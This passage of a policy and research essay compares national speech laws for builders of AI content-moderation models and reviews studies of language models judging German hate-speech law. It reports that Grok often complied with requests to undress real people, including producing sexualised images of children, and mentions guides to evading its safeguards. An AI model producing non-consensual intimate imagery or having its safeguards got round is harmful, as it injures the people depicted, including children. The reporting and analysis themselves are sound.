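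Indonesia's 2008 Pornography Law is the broadest of the laws compared here. It covers pictures, writing, sound, animation, conversation and gestures that contain obscenity or sexual exploitation and violate society's norms of decency. Balinese politicians opposed the law because nudity is more accepted in the island's art and customs, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in 2010. The following year, a court sentenced the singer Ariel to three and a half years in prison after someone leaked private videos of him with two women. Under the new Criminal Code, the maximum sentence for making or distributing pornography is ten years, with an exemption for art, culture, sport, health and science.

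Singapore, like England, asks whether a publication tends to deprave and corrupt its likely readers, but it tolerates much less.

### Post D under each system

Post D is a sexually explicit story about consenting adults. The verdicts assume that an adult wrote it to arouse, posted it on a web page without age checks and didn't sell it. Judges have so much discretion in this area that several verdicts are as much predictions about enforcement as readings of the law.

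| System | Whose standard counts | Post D |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Average person in the local community; a reasonable person for serious value | Lawful in practice, though an age-check law may apply to the site |
| EU law | None; member states decide | No EU offence |
| European Court of Human Rights | The state's view of morals, within limits | A state may punish it, especially if children can easily read it |
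| England and Wales | Likely readers | Lawful in practice |
| Germany | Minors, for most pornography | Probably an offence without age checks; lawful with them |
| India | The present-day community, as judges see it | Possibly an offence, unless it has literary merit |
| Japan | Society's accepted ideas, as judges see them | Prosecution possible but very unlikely |
| Singapore | Likely readers | Possibly an offence |
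| Indonesia | Society's norms of decency | Probably an offence, unless it counts as art |
| China | Statutory description of sexual acts; courts judge artistic value | Prohibited if it lacks artistic value; a crime if widely read |

England and Germany both let adults read erotica, but they treat a written story on a website without age checks differently. The British age-check duty exempts text, while the German offence covers it. The German result therefore depends on whether the website checks ages, which a guard model can't determine from the story.

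### Children and people who did not consent

The systems agree much more closely when an image shows a child or a real person who did not consent. All the countries compared punish the distribution of sexual images of real children, but they disagree about images of invented children. EU law covers realistic images of children who don't exist, and British law also covers some cartoons. Japan's child pornography law generally excludes drawings, and *Ashcroft* protects virtual images that are not obscene.

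Non-consensual sexual images of adults have more recently become a common target of the law. Singapore punishes the distribution of altered intimate images as well as genuine ones. Japanese prosecutors have used defamation law against people who put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Most of these laws are based on consent rather than decency, so even a mild image can be illegal.

Late in 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that number by extrapolating from a sample. It counted sexualised images of children, and some of these may not meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

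Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over a weekend in January 2026, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12, according to its *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. X then announced that Grok would stop undressing real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A country-by-country rule was an odd choice here, because a worldwide ban would have been simpler and would have blocked very little that anyone has a good reason to make.

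Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that, despite the restrictions, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. Guides to evading the safeguards were circulating openly.

By October Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission had still not reached a decision in its Digital Services Act investigation by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

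An English court may have to decide who is responsible for what Grok produces, as in the French case over the chatbot's Holocaust post. *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a claim that the British MP Jess Asato filed against xAI in June. She alleges that users had Grok produce pictures of her in a bikini and a video of someone preparing her for a sexual assault. Her claim relies on privacy and data protection law, not obscenity law.

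### Removing images and banning tools

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. For AI-made images of adults, the main elements are:

1. A reasonable person could not tell the image from a genuine one.
2. The person depicted did not consent to its publication.
3. What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
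4. The publisher intends to cause harm, or the publication causes it.

Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil liberties groups warn that platforms will delete lawful images because they have so little time to check a complaint. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK has adopted a 48-hour limit too, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

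The American offence concerns publication, so it doesn't cover someone who generates an image but doesn't publish it. In February 2026 the UK made it an offence to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to. The EU has targeted the tools used to make these images. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, supported this approach because the Digital Services Act mainly addresses how such images spread, not how people make them.

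The ban is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, and it took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

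- The system's intended purpose is to produce such material.
- The system foreseeably and reproducibly produces it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse.

The regulation lists content classification and filtering among possible safeguards, so a guard model can be part of a company's legal defence. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider would therefore need test results, and the regulation allows testers to generate child abuse material for this purpose where national law provides a defence.

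The EU definition is narrower than public anger about Grok might suggest. It excludes cartoonish images and partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts, so most of the bikini pictures, including those of Asato, would fall outside it. A guard model that follows the EU wording exactly would allow them. The definition also depends on consent, which no classifier can determine from a photograph. The regulation requires systems intended for intimate images to reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. In other systems, the safest rule for a guard is to reject any request to undress a recognisable person.

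Enforcement will be difficult because many of the tools are on small sites outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, including about one in six of the women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images online at the time. Most of the other results were links to nudification tools, requests for images or leftover search entries. On December 3, a day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

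## Deciding which countries' laws to follow, and where

Before writing speech law into a guard model, a builder has to decide which countries' laws the model will enforce. Companies, lawyers and campaigners defend four main positions: obey local law, apply international human rights law, keep one free-speech standard everywhere, or let the affected communities set the rule.

### Obeying local law

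Elon Musk defended following local law in 2022, while he was buying Twitter (now X). He said that by free speech he meant whatever the law allows, because people who want less of it can ask their government for stricter laws. The argument has some force, since nobody elected the company and defying a court may put its local staff at risk.

David Kaye, the United Nations' independent expert on free expression from 2014 to 2020, found in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018) that internet companies were committed in principle to obeying the law wherever they did business. Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, went further and applied Chinese content rules to Chinese citizens anywhere in the world.

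Musk's argument fails where people can't easily change the law. In August 2026 X blocked the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu's presidential campaign office inside Turkey, according to Reuters' *X says Turkish court ordered block of Istanbul Mayor Imamoglu’s candidacy account* (2026). The block kept voters there from seeing the campaign posts of İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul and an opposition candidate who might have changed the law.

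X replied that Turkish law required the block and that it was challenging the order in court. A company that leaves the country can't challenge orders this way, and its users there lose the whole service. But lawsuits work only if judges are independent and there are few orders. Bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026) counts nearly 5,000 orders against X accounts between September and November 2026, more than in the previous decade.

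### Applying human rights law

Kaye recommended that companies treat human rights law as the authoritative global standard, instead of national laws or their own interests. He argued that national laws can't supply common rules for users in many countries, and that citing human rights law gives a company a stronger basis for resisting a government. Douek (2019) recalls in *New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech* that the idea was fairly far from the mainstream before Kaye's report and had become more accepted a year later.

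The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) are milder than this. They are not binding, and where local law conflicts with human rights, they ask companies to respect those rights as far as possible. Kaye advised companies to demand written orders with a valid legal basis, interpret them narrowly and explore every legal challenge. Others call for open refusal. In October 2026, the free expression group ARTICLE 19, Human Rights Watch and other organisations urged platforms not to comply with arbitrary Turkish blocking orders (Turkey Litigation Support Project, *Türkiye’de internet sansürüne son verilmeli, platformlar bu sansüre ortak olmamalı*).

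The history of the main treaty behind these "universal" standards, the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), gives limited support to critics who say the standards are really Western. Article 20 requires states to ban incitement to hatred. Most Western states voted against this clause in 1961, while the Soviet bloc and many Asian, African and Latin American states supported it. *US Ratification of International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* records that the United States ratified the covenant in 1992 on the condition that Article 20 would not require it to restrict constitutionally protected speech. Seventeen states, including the United Kingdom, have reservations or declarations about the article, according to CCPR Centre's *List of ICCPR reservations*.

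The critics have a better case on religion. From the late 1990s, the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and its allies campaigned for international recognition of "defamation of religion". Von Kessler's *Same Horse, Different Color* describes how opposition from some Western democracies and human rights groups led to a compromise that focused on incitement instead. UN bodies now reject most blasphemy laws, but India and Indonesia, both parties to the covenant, still punish insults to religion. Singapore has never joined the covenant, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

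### One free-speech standard everywhere

In 2012 Twitter's UK manager, Tony Wang, called the company "the free speech wing of the free speech party". Andrew Torba, the founder of the social network Gab, holds a stricter version of this position, and Gab broadly allows political speech that the US First Amendment protects. A single standard is easy to explain and gives governments nothing to bargain over, whereas a company that builds a blocking tool for one government will soon get requests from others. Twitter's history supports this concern. It introduced country-specific blocking in 2012 and first used it that autumn against a German neo-Nazi group. Within a few years Turkey was among the governments that requested the most removals.

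But a single American standard applies American law to people who never chose it, and speech that is tolerable in the United States can contribute to killings elsewhere. Kaye (2019), in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, cites Facebook's failure to deal with incitement against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Defenders of the American standard can reply that Facebook's rules were already stricter than the First Amendment, and that the company failed to enforce them because it had very few moderators who read Burmese. That reply is good for Facebook but less convincing for a guard model. Much of the abuse described the Rohingya as vermin or invaders without calling for imminent violence, so a guard that followed *Brandenburg* would have allowed it.

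### Letting communities decide

Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that he hoped Facebook's rules could "more accurately reflect the values of the community in different places". Outsiders often misread slurs, jokes and nudity, and the people a rule affects know the most about its effects. Kaye suggests that indigenous groups could help companies recognise the cultural and artistic context of nudity. In a 2023 experiment with AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot.

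A community is rarely unanimous, though, and a majority may want to silence a minority. In many countries a vote on obscenity could easily ban any friendly mention of homosexuality. Kaye criticised rules based on generic and self-serving "community" needs as unstable and unpredictable. He proposed seeking out groups that have faced censorship or discrimination and taking their concerns into account. Communities are very useful for judging what a phrase means locally, but somebody else still has to limit what the majority may ban.

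The most defensible default for a builder who serves several countries combines parts of these positions. The builder can use human rights law to rule out local laws that a guard model should not enforce, apply each remaining law only in the country that passed it, and rely on local people to say what the words mean.

### The test in Article 19

Article 19 of the covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds, "regardless of frontiers". Article 19(3) allows a restriction only if it passes three steps, which resemble those of the European Court of Human Rights:

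1. **Legality.** A law provides for the restriction. It must be public, and precise enough for people to know what they may say and for officials to know what they may restrict.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The restriction protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. No other aim counts.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The government shows a specific threat with a direct and immediate connection to the speech, and uses the least intrusive measure that would work.

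The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, gives these explanations in General Comment No. 34 (2011), its interpretation of Article 19. The Committee allows governments no margin of appreciation, so its test is stricter than that of the European Court of Human Rights.

The test is much less helpful with sexual content. Protecting public morals is a legitimate aim, and the Committee's main limit is that a moral rule must not come exclusively from a single social, philosophical or religious tradition. A country that bans Post D, the explicit story about consenting adults, must still show that the ban is necessary, but the covenant doesn't say how explicit a story may be.

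### The duty in Article 20 and the Rabat factors

Article 19 permits some restrictions, but Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. States needn't make such advocacy a crime, and any ban must also pass the Article 19 test.

To help courts recognise such advocacy, the United Nations held expert workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago in 2011, and a final one in Rabat in 2012. The resulting Rabat Plan of Action proposes six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime. Most of them concern facts that a guard model can't find in the text:

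| Factor | What a court examines | Can a guard tell from the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and political conditions when the speech appeared | No |
| Speaker | The speaker's standing with the audience | Rarely |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; recklessness is not enough | Sometimes |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the speech is, and its style and arguments | Mostly |
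| Extent | Reach, frequency, and whether the audience could act on it | No |
| Likelihood | A reasonable probability of inciting action against the group | No |

According to the one-page summary *Threshold test* (2022), a statement must satisfy all six factors to be a crime. Kaye advises companies to weigh the same factors without applying them as a criminal court would. This is sensible for a chatbot because it has no standing in society and usually answers one person at a time.

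Post A calls a religion's members criminals who should be expelled. It would probably fall short of the Rabat threshold if an unknown user wrote it in a calm year, but might meet the threshold if a party leader repeated it on television during riots. A country can restrict speech that falls below the threshold, but it must justify the restriction under Article 19 and can't rely on the duty in Article 20.

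Some European laws also fail the test. General Comment 34 says that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the covenant, which puts the German and French denial offences in doubt. In *Faurisson v. France* (1996), the Committee had accepted a French conviction for Holocaust denial on its particular facts, partly because the statements could strengthen antisemitism. A builder could therefore defend a German rule on post C as a measure against incitement. But if the builder makes no similar allowance for India's rule on post E and can't explain why, a charge of Western bias would be fair.

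### Turkey's order against Grok

On July 9, 2025, a criminal court in Ankara blocked access in Turkey to some posts by the chatbot Grok. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that, according to the authorities, Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Such insults are crimes in Turkey and carry sentences of up to four years. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish internet law expert, said the authorities had identified about 50 posts and justified the block as protecting public order.

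Legality is the easiest step for Turkey because the offences are in published statutes, though the word "insult" gives prosecutors wide discretion. Protecting a person's reputation is a legitimate aim, but the Turkish government defends its law as protecting the dignity of the president's office, which is not on the covenant's list of legitimate aims.

The order fails most plainly on necessity. Under General Comment 34, an insult to a public figure is not enough by itself to justify a penalty, and a law should not punish an insult more severely because of the victim's identity. Turkish law does this, with a maximum sentence of four years for insulting the president and two for an ordinary insult. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case about the same offence, *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), and called on Turkey to change the law. The reports of the Grok case also mention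 no specific threat to public order from the posts.

The Committee allows bans on disrespect for religion only where the speech amounts to incitement under Article 20(2), so a ban could cover a post that urged violence against believers but not one that only mocked their religion.

A builder who accepts this analysis should leave "insulting the president" out of the guard model's rules, but the government could respond by blocking the whole service. Turkey's transport minister said it would block Grok entirely if necessary, and millions of people would then lose the service over about 50 posts. A reasonable compromise is to block the named posts inside Turkey, publish the order and appeal against it. Adding a category to the guard is much worse, because the guard would then suppress new answers that no judge has seen. It could easily treat a factual answer about corruption allegations as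 an insult.

That risk is realistic. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) describes blocked posts about allegations involving officials and public institutions, including claims of favouritism. The count is lower than 50, perhaps because it covers only orders on national security and public order grounds. In September 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account, according to IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*, although the order had not taken effect when the report appeared. Blocking the whole account is even harder to justify than blocking individual posts, because General Comment 34 generally requires online restrictions to target specific content.

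The company can still remove crude abuse under its own rules. In a statement quoted in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), xAI said it was removing "inappropriate posts" and had acted against hate speech, but didn't mention Turkish law. Users can't tell from such wording whether a company is enforcing its own policy or a government's, so a guard model's logs should record whether each rule came from the company or a government.

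### China's security requirements

China gives builders a list of risk categories. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including inciting subversion, damaging the country's image, promoting ethnic hatred and spreading obscenity.

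The 2024 document is unusually specific about testing:

- Providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable.
- They need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.
- They need another 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5%.

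The last requirement limits over-flagging, which few speech laws do. It stops a provider from refusing every political question, but it doesn't protect dissent, since a model can pass by giving officially acceptable answers.

Some items on the list could pass the human rights test, but others fail it. The ban on promoting ethnic hatred overlaps with Article 20(2), though Pu Zhiqiang's conviction shows that Chinese courts can use that offence against a government critic. A ban on obscenity can serve the legitimate aim of protecting public morals. Protecting a country's image is not a legitimate aim under Article 19(3), and neither is protecting the state from "subversion of State power", which Kaye specifically rejects as a ground for restricting speech. China never ratified the covenant, but Kaye's recommendation to companies doesn't depend on ratification.

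In practice a provider can't enforce only the Chinese rules it finds acceptable. Chatbots for the Chinese public must go through a security assessment and be registered with the authorities, so a provider has to either enforce the political rules or stay out of the market. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, though not only for this reason. A provider that does enter should at least keep the political rules out of the guard model it runs in other countries.

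### Blocking by country

A service needn't apply a law to all its users, even if the law passes the test. To block by country, it estimates where each user is, usually from their internet address, and withholds an answer only if the rules for that place forbid it. Users can evade this with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be elsewhere. If the guard model runs behind another company's app, the request may come from that company's server in Virginia while the user is in Jakarta, so the app has to pass on the user's location.

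In 2000 LICRA, a French anti-racism organisation, and a Jewish students' union sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Yahoo argued that it couldn't identify French visitors. Three experts estimated that it could identify about 70% of them from their internet addresses, and about 90% if it asked the rest to declare their location. The judge considered that good enough and ordered Yahoo to block access from France. Yahoo soon banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide. A Californian judge held the French order unenforceable in the United States, but in 2006 an appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether enforcing the order would violate Yahoo's right to free speech.

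The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has since considered whether an order can apply worldwide in *Google v. CNIL* (2019), a case about the right to have search engines remove certain links about oneself. The French privacy regulator had fined Google for removing such links only from its European sites. The Court held that EU law requires search engines to remove the links across the EU and to stop or seriously discourage European users from reaching them through other versions of the search engine. EU law does not require worldwide removal, but it doesn't forbid a national authority from ordering it.

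Nine days later the Court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019). A Facebook user had called an Austrian politician a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf", and Austrian courts found the post defamatory. The Court held that EU law doesn't prevent national courts from ordering Facebook to remove such a post worldwide, within the limits of international law. An order may also cover posts with an equivalent message if it is specific enough for Facebook to find them without making its own legal assessment. Under that rule, a guard model could search for paraphrases of a listed insult, but deciding whether a new insult is defamatory would go beyond it.

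The two judgments leave worldwide removal orders possible but don't make them routine. Kaye objected that such orders benefit the most restrictive censors and asked governments to seek removal separately in each country. If Austria can order the worldwide removal of an insult to a politician, Turkey can demand the same for insults to its president.

### Objections from Washington

US officials have turned this concern into policy. In August 2025, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws could violate US consumer protection law. In December, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. A year later, European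 regulators still faced intense US pressure to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act, as Vergnolle notes.

Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued in reports published in July 2025 and February 2026 that platforms tend to have one set of rules worldwide, so European pressure on those rules also silences Americans. Kaye's 2018 finding that platforms such as Meta generally applied their own terms worldwide gives this argument some support. But the argument is weak when a guard model applies a German rule only to users in Germany. Country blocking therefore answers much of the objection, which a single strict rule for everyone would invite.

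### Language and location

The language of a request is a poor guide to which country's law applies. Some builders may be tempted to rely on it, applying German rules to German text and Turkish rules to Turkish text, because language is easy to detect and requires no information about the user. But English alone covers the United States, England, India and Singapore, whose laws treat posts A and E differently. Chinese is a main language of both mainland China and Taiwan, whose rules on political speech differ greatly.

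The errors also fall heavily on migrants and exiles. Roughly three million people in Germany have Turkish roots. A guard that applied Turkish law to Turkish text would stop a Berlin resident from mocking Erdoğan in Turkish, while letting someone in Istanbul mock him in English. It would also extend Turkey's speech rules to people who had left the country, much as Tencent's terms do with China's rules for Chinese citizens abroad.

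The choice of law should depend on where the service offers the answer and, for publication offences, where the user intends to publish it. An operator that knows neither should apply only the rules shared by all the countries it serves. Language still matters for interpretation, because a word may be a slur in Singapore or a harmless idiom in Austria.

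## Turning a statute into questions a model can answer

A builder who decides to apply German law to users in Germany still has to put that law into a form a guard model can use. The quickest way is to paste the statute into the model's instructions and ask whether a text breaks it. A slower way is to split the offence into its elements, get a yes or no from the model on each, and derive the verdict from the answers. Lawyers already work like this. German law students learn to test each element in turn, and American students learn a similar routine of issue, rule, application and conclusion.

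### Section 130(1) as a formula

The German offence of incitement to hatred has two variants in section 130(1). Number 1 covers incitement and calls for violence, and number 2 covers attacks on human dignity. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, writes number 1 as a formula:

- offence = attacking action AND suited to disturb the public peace AND protected target
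- attacking action = incites hatred OR calls for violent or arbitrary measures
- protected target = national, racial, religious or ethnic group OR section of the population OR individual attacked for belonging to one of these

The formula needs six answers from the model. Number 2 would need another branch, which would require that the content insults, maliciously disparages or defames, and that it also violates human dignity.

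Von Cossel applies the formula to a post that calls "German potatoes" a degenerate, subhuman race that deserves to be wiped out and replaced. "Potato" is a derogatory slang word for ethnic Germans.

| Condition | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking action | Yes | The post calls for violence |
| Protected target | Yes | Germans are a national group, and also a section of the population, since they make up only about 90% of residents |
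| Suited to disturb the public peace | No | As the majority, Germans don't face a realistic threat of exclusion |

Yes AND no AND yes gives no, so the post is not an offence under number 1. Von Cossel calls this a contested boundary case, and the third answer relies on a legal commentary that other lawyers may dispute. But the formula helps locate the disagreement, since a lawyer who thinks the post is criminal can accept the first two answers and argue about the third.

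Requiring all three conditions also makes a model miss more offences. If it recognises each condition in 90% of the posts that meet it, and its mistakes are independent, it will find only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the offences. But it will raise fewer false alarms, because it flags a harmless post only when it is wrong about every condition the post fails.

### A decision tree for laypeople

Zufall and colleagues had earlier built a simpler tree from the EU framework decision. Its two main questions are whether the post addresses a group, or a member of a group, defined by race, religion or origin, and whether it incites hatred or violence against that target. A post counts as punishable if both answers are yes. They left out the optional condition about public order, so the potato post would probably count as punishable under their tree.

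They tried the tree on people before they tried it on a model. German prosecutors have to open an investigation when they see a punishable post, so the researchers gave them invented ones. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, later reused 150 of these posts and measured how well different people matched the experts' labels:

| Annotators | Cohen's kappa |
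|---|---|
| Three legal experts, compared with one another | 0.79 |
| Two laypeople following the tree | 0.48 |
| Three laypeople with only the statute | 0.31 |

The tree closed about a third of the gap between laypeople and experts. This is only a rough estimate because each group had two or three people, but it is plausible that the tree helped, since it came with definitions and examples from German court decisions.

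Training a model was harder, mainly because punishable posts are so rare. Hardly any of the abusive tweets qualified, so Zufall and colleagues added invented posts, posts from court cases and posts collected by an anti-hate initiative. They still ended up with only 40 punishable posts in about 1,000. They trained a small German language model in two ways:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
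| Predict "punishable" directly | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Predict target and conduct, then apply the tree | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The direct model flagged roughly 16 posts, 11 of them correctly, while the tree flagged roughly 42, 17 of them correctly. The difference in F1 is too small to mean much with 40 positive examples. The scores on the separate questions are more informative. The model reached an F1 of 0.83 on whether a post mentions a group and 0.72 on incitement to violence, but only 0.11 on incitement to hatred, for which it had just 14 training examples.

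The direct model's mistakes were often about the target. It flagged a post that repeated the word "deport" but named nobody. It also flagged a call to castrate gay men, a group the EU minimum does not cover. It missed a chant about building a metro from Jerusalem to Auschwitz, which leaves the reader to infer the target.

The tree makes it easier to adapt a model to several countries, which F1 doesn't measure. The annotators also recorded attacks on groups outside the EU minimum, such as women and refugees, so a team can change the list of protected groups without relabelling who each post attacks. Changing what counts as inciting hatred is harder, because the annotators applied a German definition.

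### Prompts from the constitution, the code and the courts

Ludwig and colleagues tested whether general language models could do the task without training. They prompted four open models from 2024 (Command R+, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Qwen 2) with three levels of legal material. At the constitutional level, they asked whether Article 5 of the German constitution, which protects free expression, covers the post. At the statutory level, they asked whether the post is criminal under section 130(1), and provided the section's title alone, its full text, a simplified text or a series of sub-questions. At the case-law level, they added court definitions, decided examples or both. They averaged each result over six wordings of the prompt.

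Giving the models more legal detail did not reliably improve their agreement with the experts. The four models' best kappas against the experts ranged from 0.29 to 0.41, below that of the laypeople who used the tree. Three of the four did best when given only the title of a provision. Splitting the statute into sub-questions gave kappas of 0.21 for Command R+ and 0.20 for Qwen 2, while the other two did no better than chance. Adding court definitions improved on those results for all four models, but adding only examples made the results worse, partly because the models often refused to continue when given more hate speech.

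Ludwig and colleagues also measured how often the models contradicted themselves by judging a post both protected by free expression and punishable, or neither. With only the titles of the provisions, this happened in 60% of cases for Command R+ and 27% for Qwen 2. With the full texts, the rate fell to 34% for Command R+ but rose to 38% for Qwen 2. These figures probably overstate the problem a little, since a personal insult can lose constitutional protection without being incitement to hatred.

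In the most damaging test, the researchers replaced section 130 in the prompt with irrelevant or non-existent sections and compared the resulting verdicts with the experts' labels for section 130. A model that took the section number into account should have answered no every time, which would give a kappa of about zero. Command R+ scored 0.52 when the prompt cited section 123, which is about trespass, and 0.41 for section 1000, which does not exist, but only 0.32 with the correct section. Its verdicts evidently depended on how hateful the posts were rather than on which section the prompt cited.

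When given the text of the wrong section, Command R+ fell to between 0.03 and 0.07, as it should, but Qwen 2 still reached as high as 0.34. Builders should repeat this test, which is easy to run, because a guard model that gives the same verdicts under a trespass law isn't applying the hate speech law.

The sub-questions failed for much the same reason as in the earlier study. Qwen 2 recognised calls for violence fairly well, with a kappa of up to 0.68, but neither it nor Command R+ scored above 0.05 on incitement to hatred. Combining the answers with AND and OR rules cannot correct an answer that is close to random.

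### Letting a program combine the answers

Von Cossel separates answering the questions from applying the legal logic more strictly. A language model answers each question with a yes or no, using a short legal note drawn from commentaries and court decisions, and an ordinary program then applies the logic. A legal researcher with no specialist knowledge of section 130 built the tree in about three hours, then spent another four to five hours refining it on some 50 posts from outside the test data.

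Von Cossel compared the tree with two kinds of prompt. The short prompt only named section 130(1) and asked for a yes-or-no answer. The long prompt contained the statute, the definitions and the logical relations between the elements, and told the model to work through them in order. The model's final verdict did not have to match its answers on the elements. The reference labels came from Zufall and colleagues' data, limited to the 868 posts on which both lay annotators agreed.

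| Model | Tree: precision / recall | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

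With prompts alone, between half and three quarters of the flagged posts were not violations. For the best three models, the tree reduced that share to between 14% and 20% and still found more than four fifths of the violations. The long prompt contained much the same law as the tree, so a lack of legal information can't explain the improvement. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking the questions separately and how much from the program's strict logic.

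The tree did badly with the other three models. DeepSeek V3 still flagged more harmless posts than punishable ones, OSS 120B missed half the violations, and GPT-5 mini missed 86%. Von Cossel suggests that models trained to reason at length may perform poorly when given tightly prescribed steps, but GPT-o1 is such a model and did well. Another possible reason is that the tree was developed with GPT-4o. Whatever the cause, a team that replaces the model behind a working tree has to test everything again.

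The reference labels are weaker. They come from laypeople, and leaving out the posts they disagreed on removes many of the hard cases. The annotation scheme also omits the public peace condition, which decided the potato example. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the models judged that condition correctly, and a system that rightly cleared a post on that ground could score lower for it.

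Von Cossel also used 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, only nine of which were punishable. GPT-4o with the tree found eight of the nine and raised five false alarms, while the long prompt found all nine but raised 22 false alarms. GPT-5 mini with the tree flagged only one post, which was not punishable. Finding eight of nine posts is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. The evidence for fewer false alarms is stronger, because the set contains 93 posts that are not punishable.

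Von Cossel also has an interest in the result because of an affiliation with the Rulemapping Group, the company whose method the paper evaluates. Von Cossel ran the tests on proprietary commercial software. Others can use the published outputs to check the arithmetic, and anyone can build a similar tree with other software, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence than another test by the same company.

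Most of the prompt-only versions also flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes for a mere mention, although the task covered only section 130(1) and denial falls under section 130(3). The tree avoided this mistake, but used alone it would let through post C, which denies the Holocaust. Covering German law requires a second tree for denial, with the exemption for art, scholarship and reporting as a NOT condition.

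Exceptions of this kind are another reason to leave the logic to a program. Frontier models made errors even when given the full legislation, which *Confidently Wrong* (2026) attributes to the way the parts of a rule combine. In *xList-Hate* (2026), by contrast, a language model answers questions drawn from legal, policy and academic definitions, and a much simpler model, a decision tree, learns from labelled examples how to combine the answers. This may predict the labels well, but the tree can drop a question that rarely changes the outcome, even though every element of a criminal offence is mandatory.

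### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies are now old. More recent evidence comes from GermEval 2026, a competition in which teams test their systems on the same German data. One of its tasks covers sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code, on insult and defamation, so it is a test of the method and not of section 130. The organisers released 3,263 labelled tweets from a right-wing extremist network, of which about 13% were criminally relevant. The labels follow six yes-or-no steps:

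1. Does the post target a living person or a specific group?
2. Is it disparaging?
3. Is it a value judgment, as opposed to a factual claim?
4. If so, is it a taboo-breaking insult meant only to defame?
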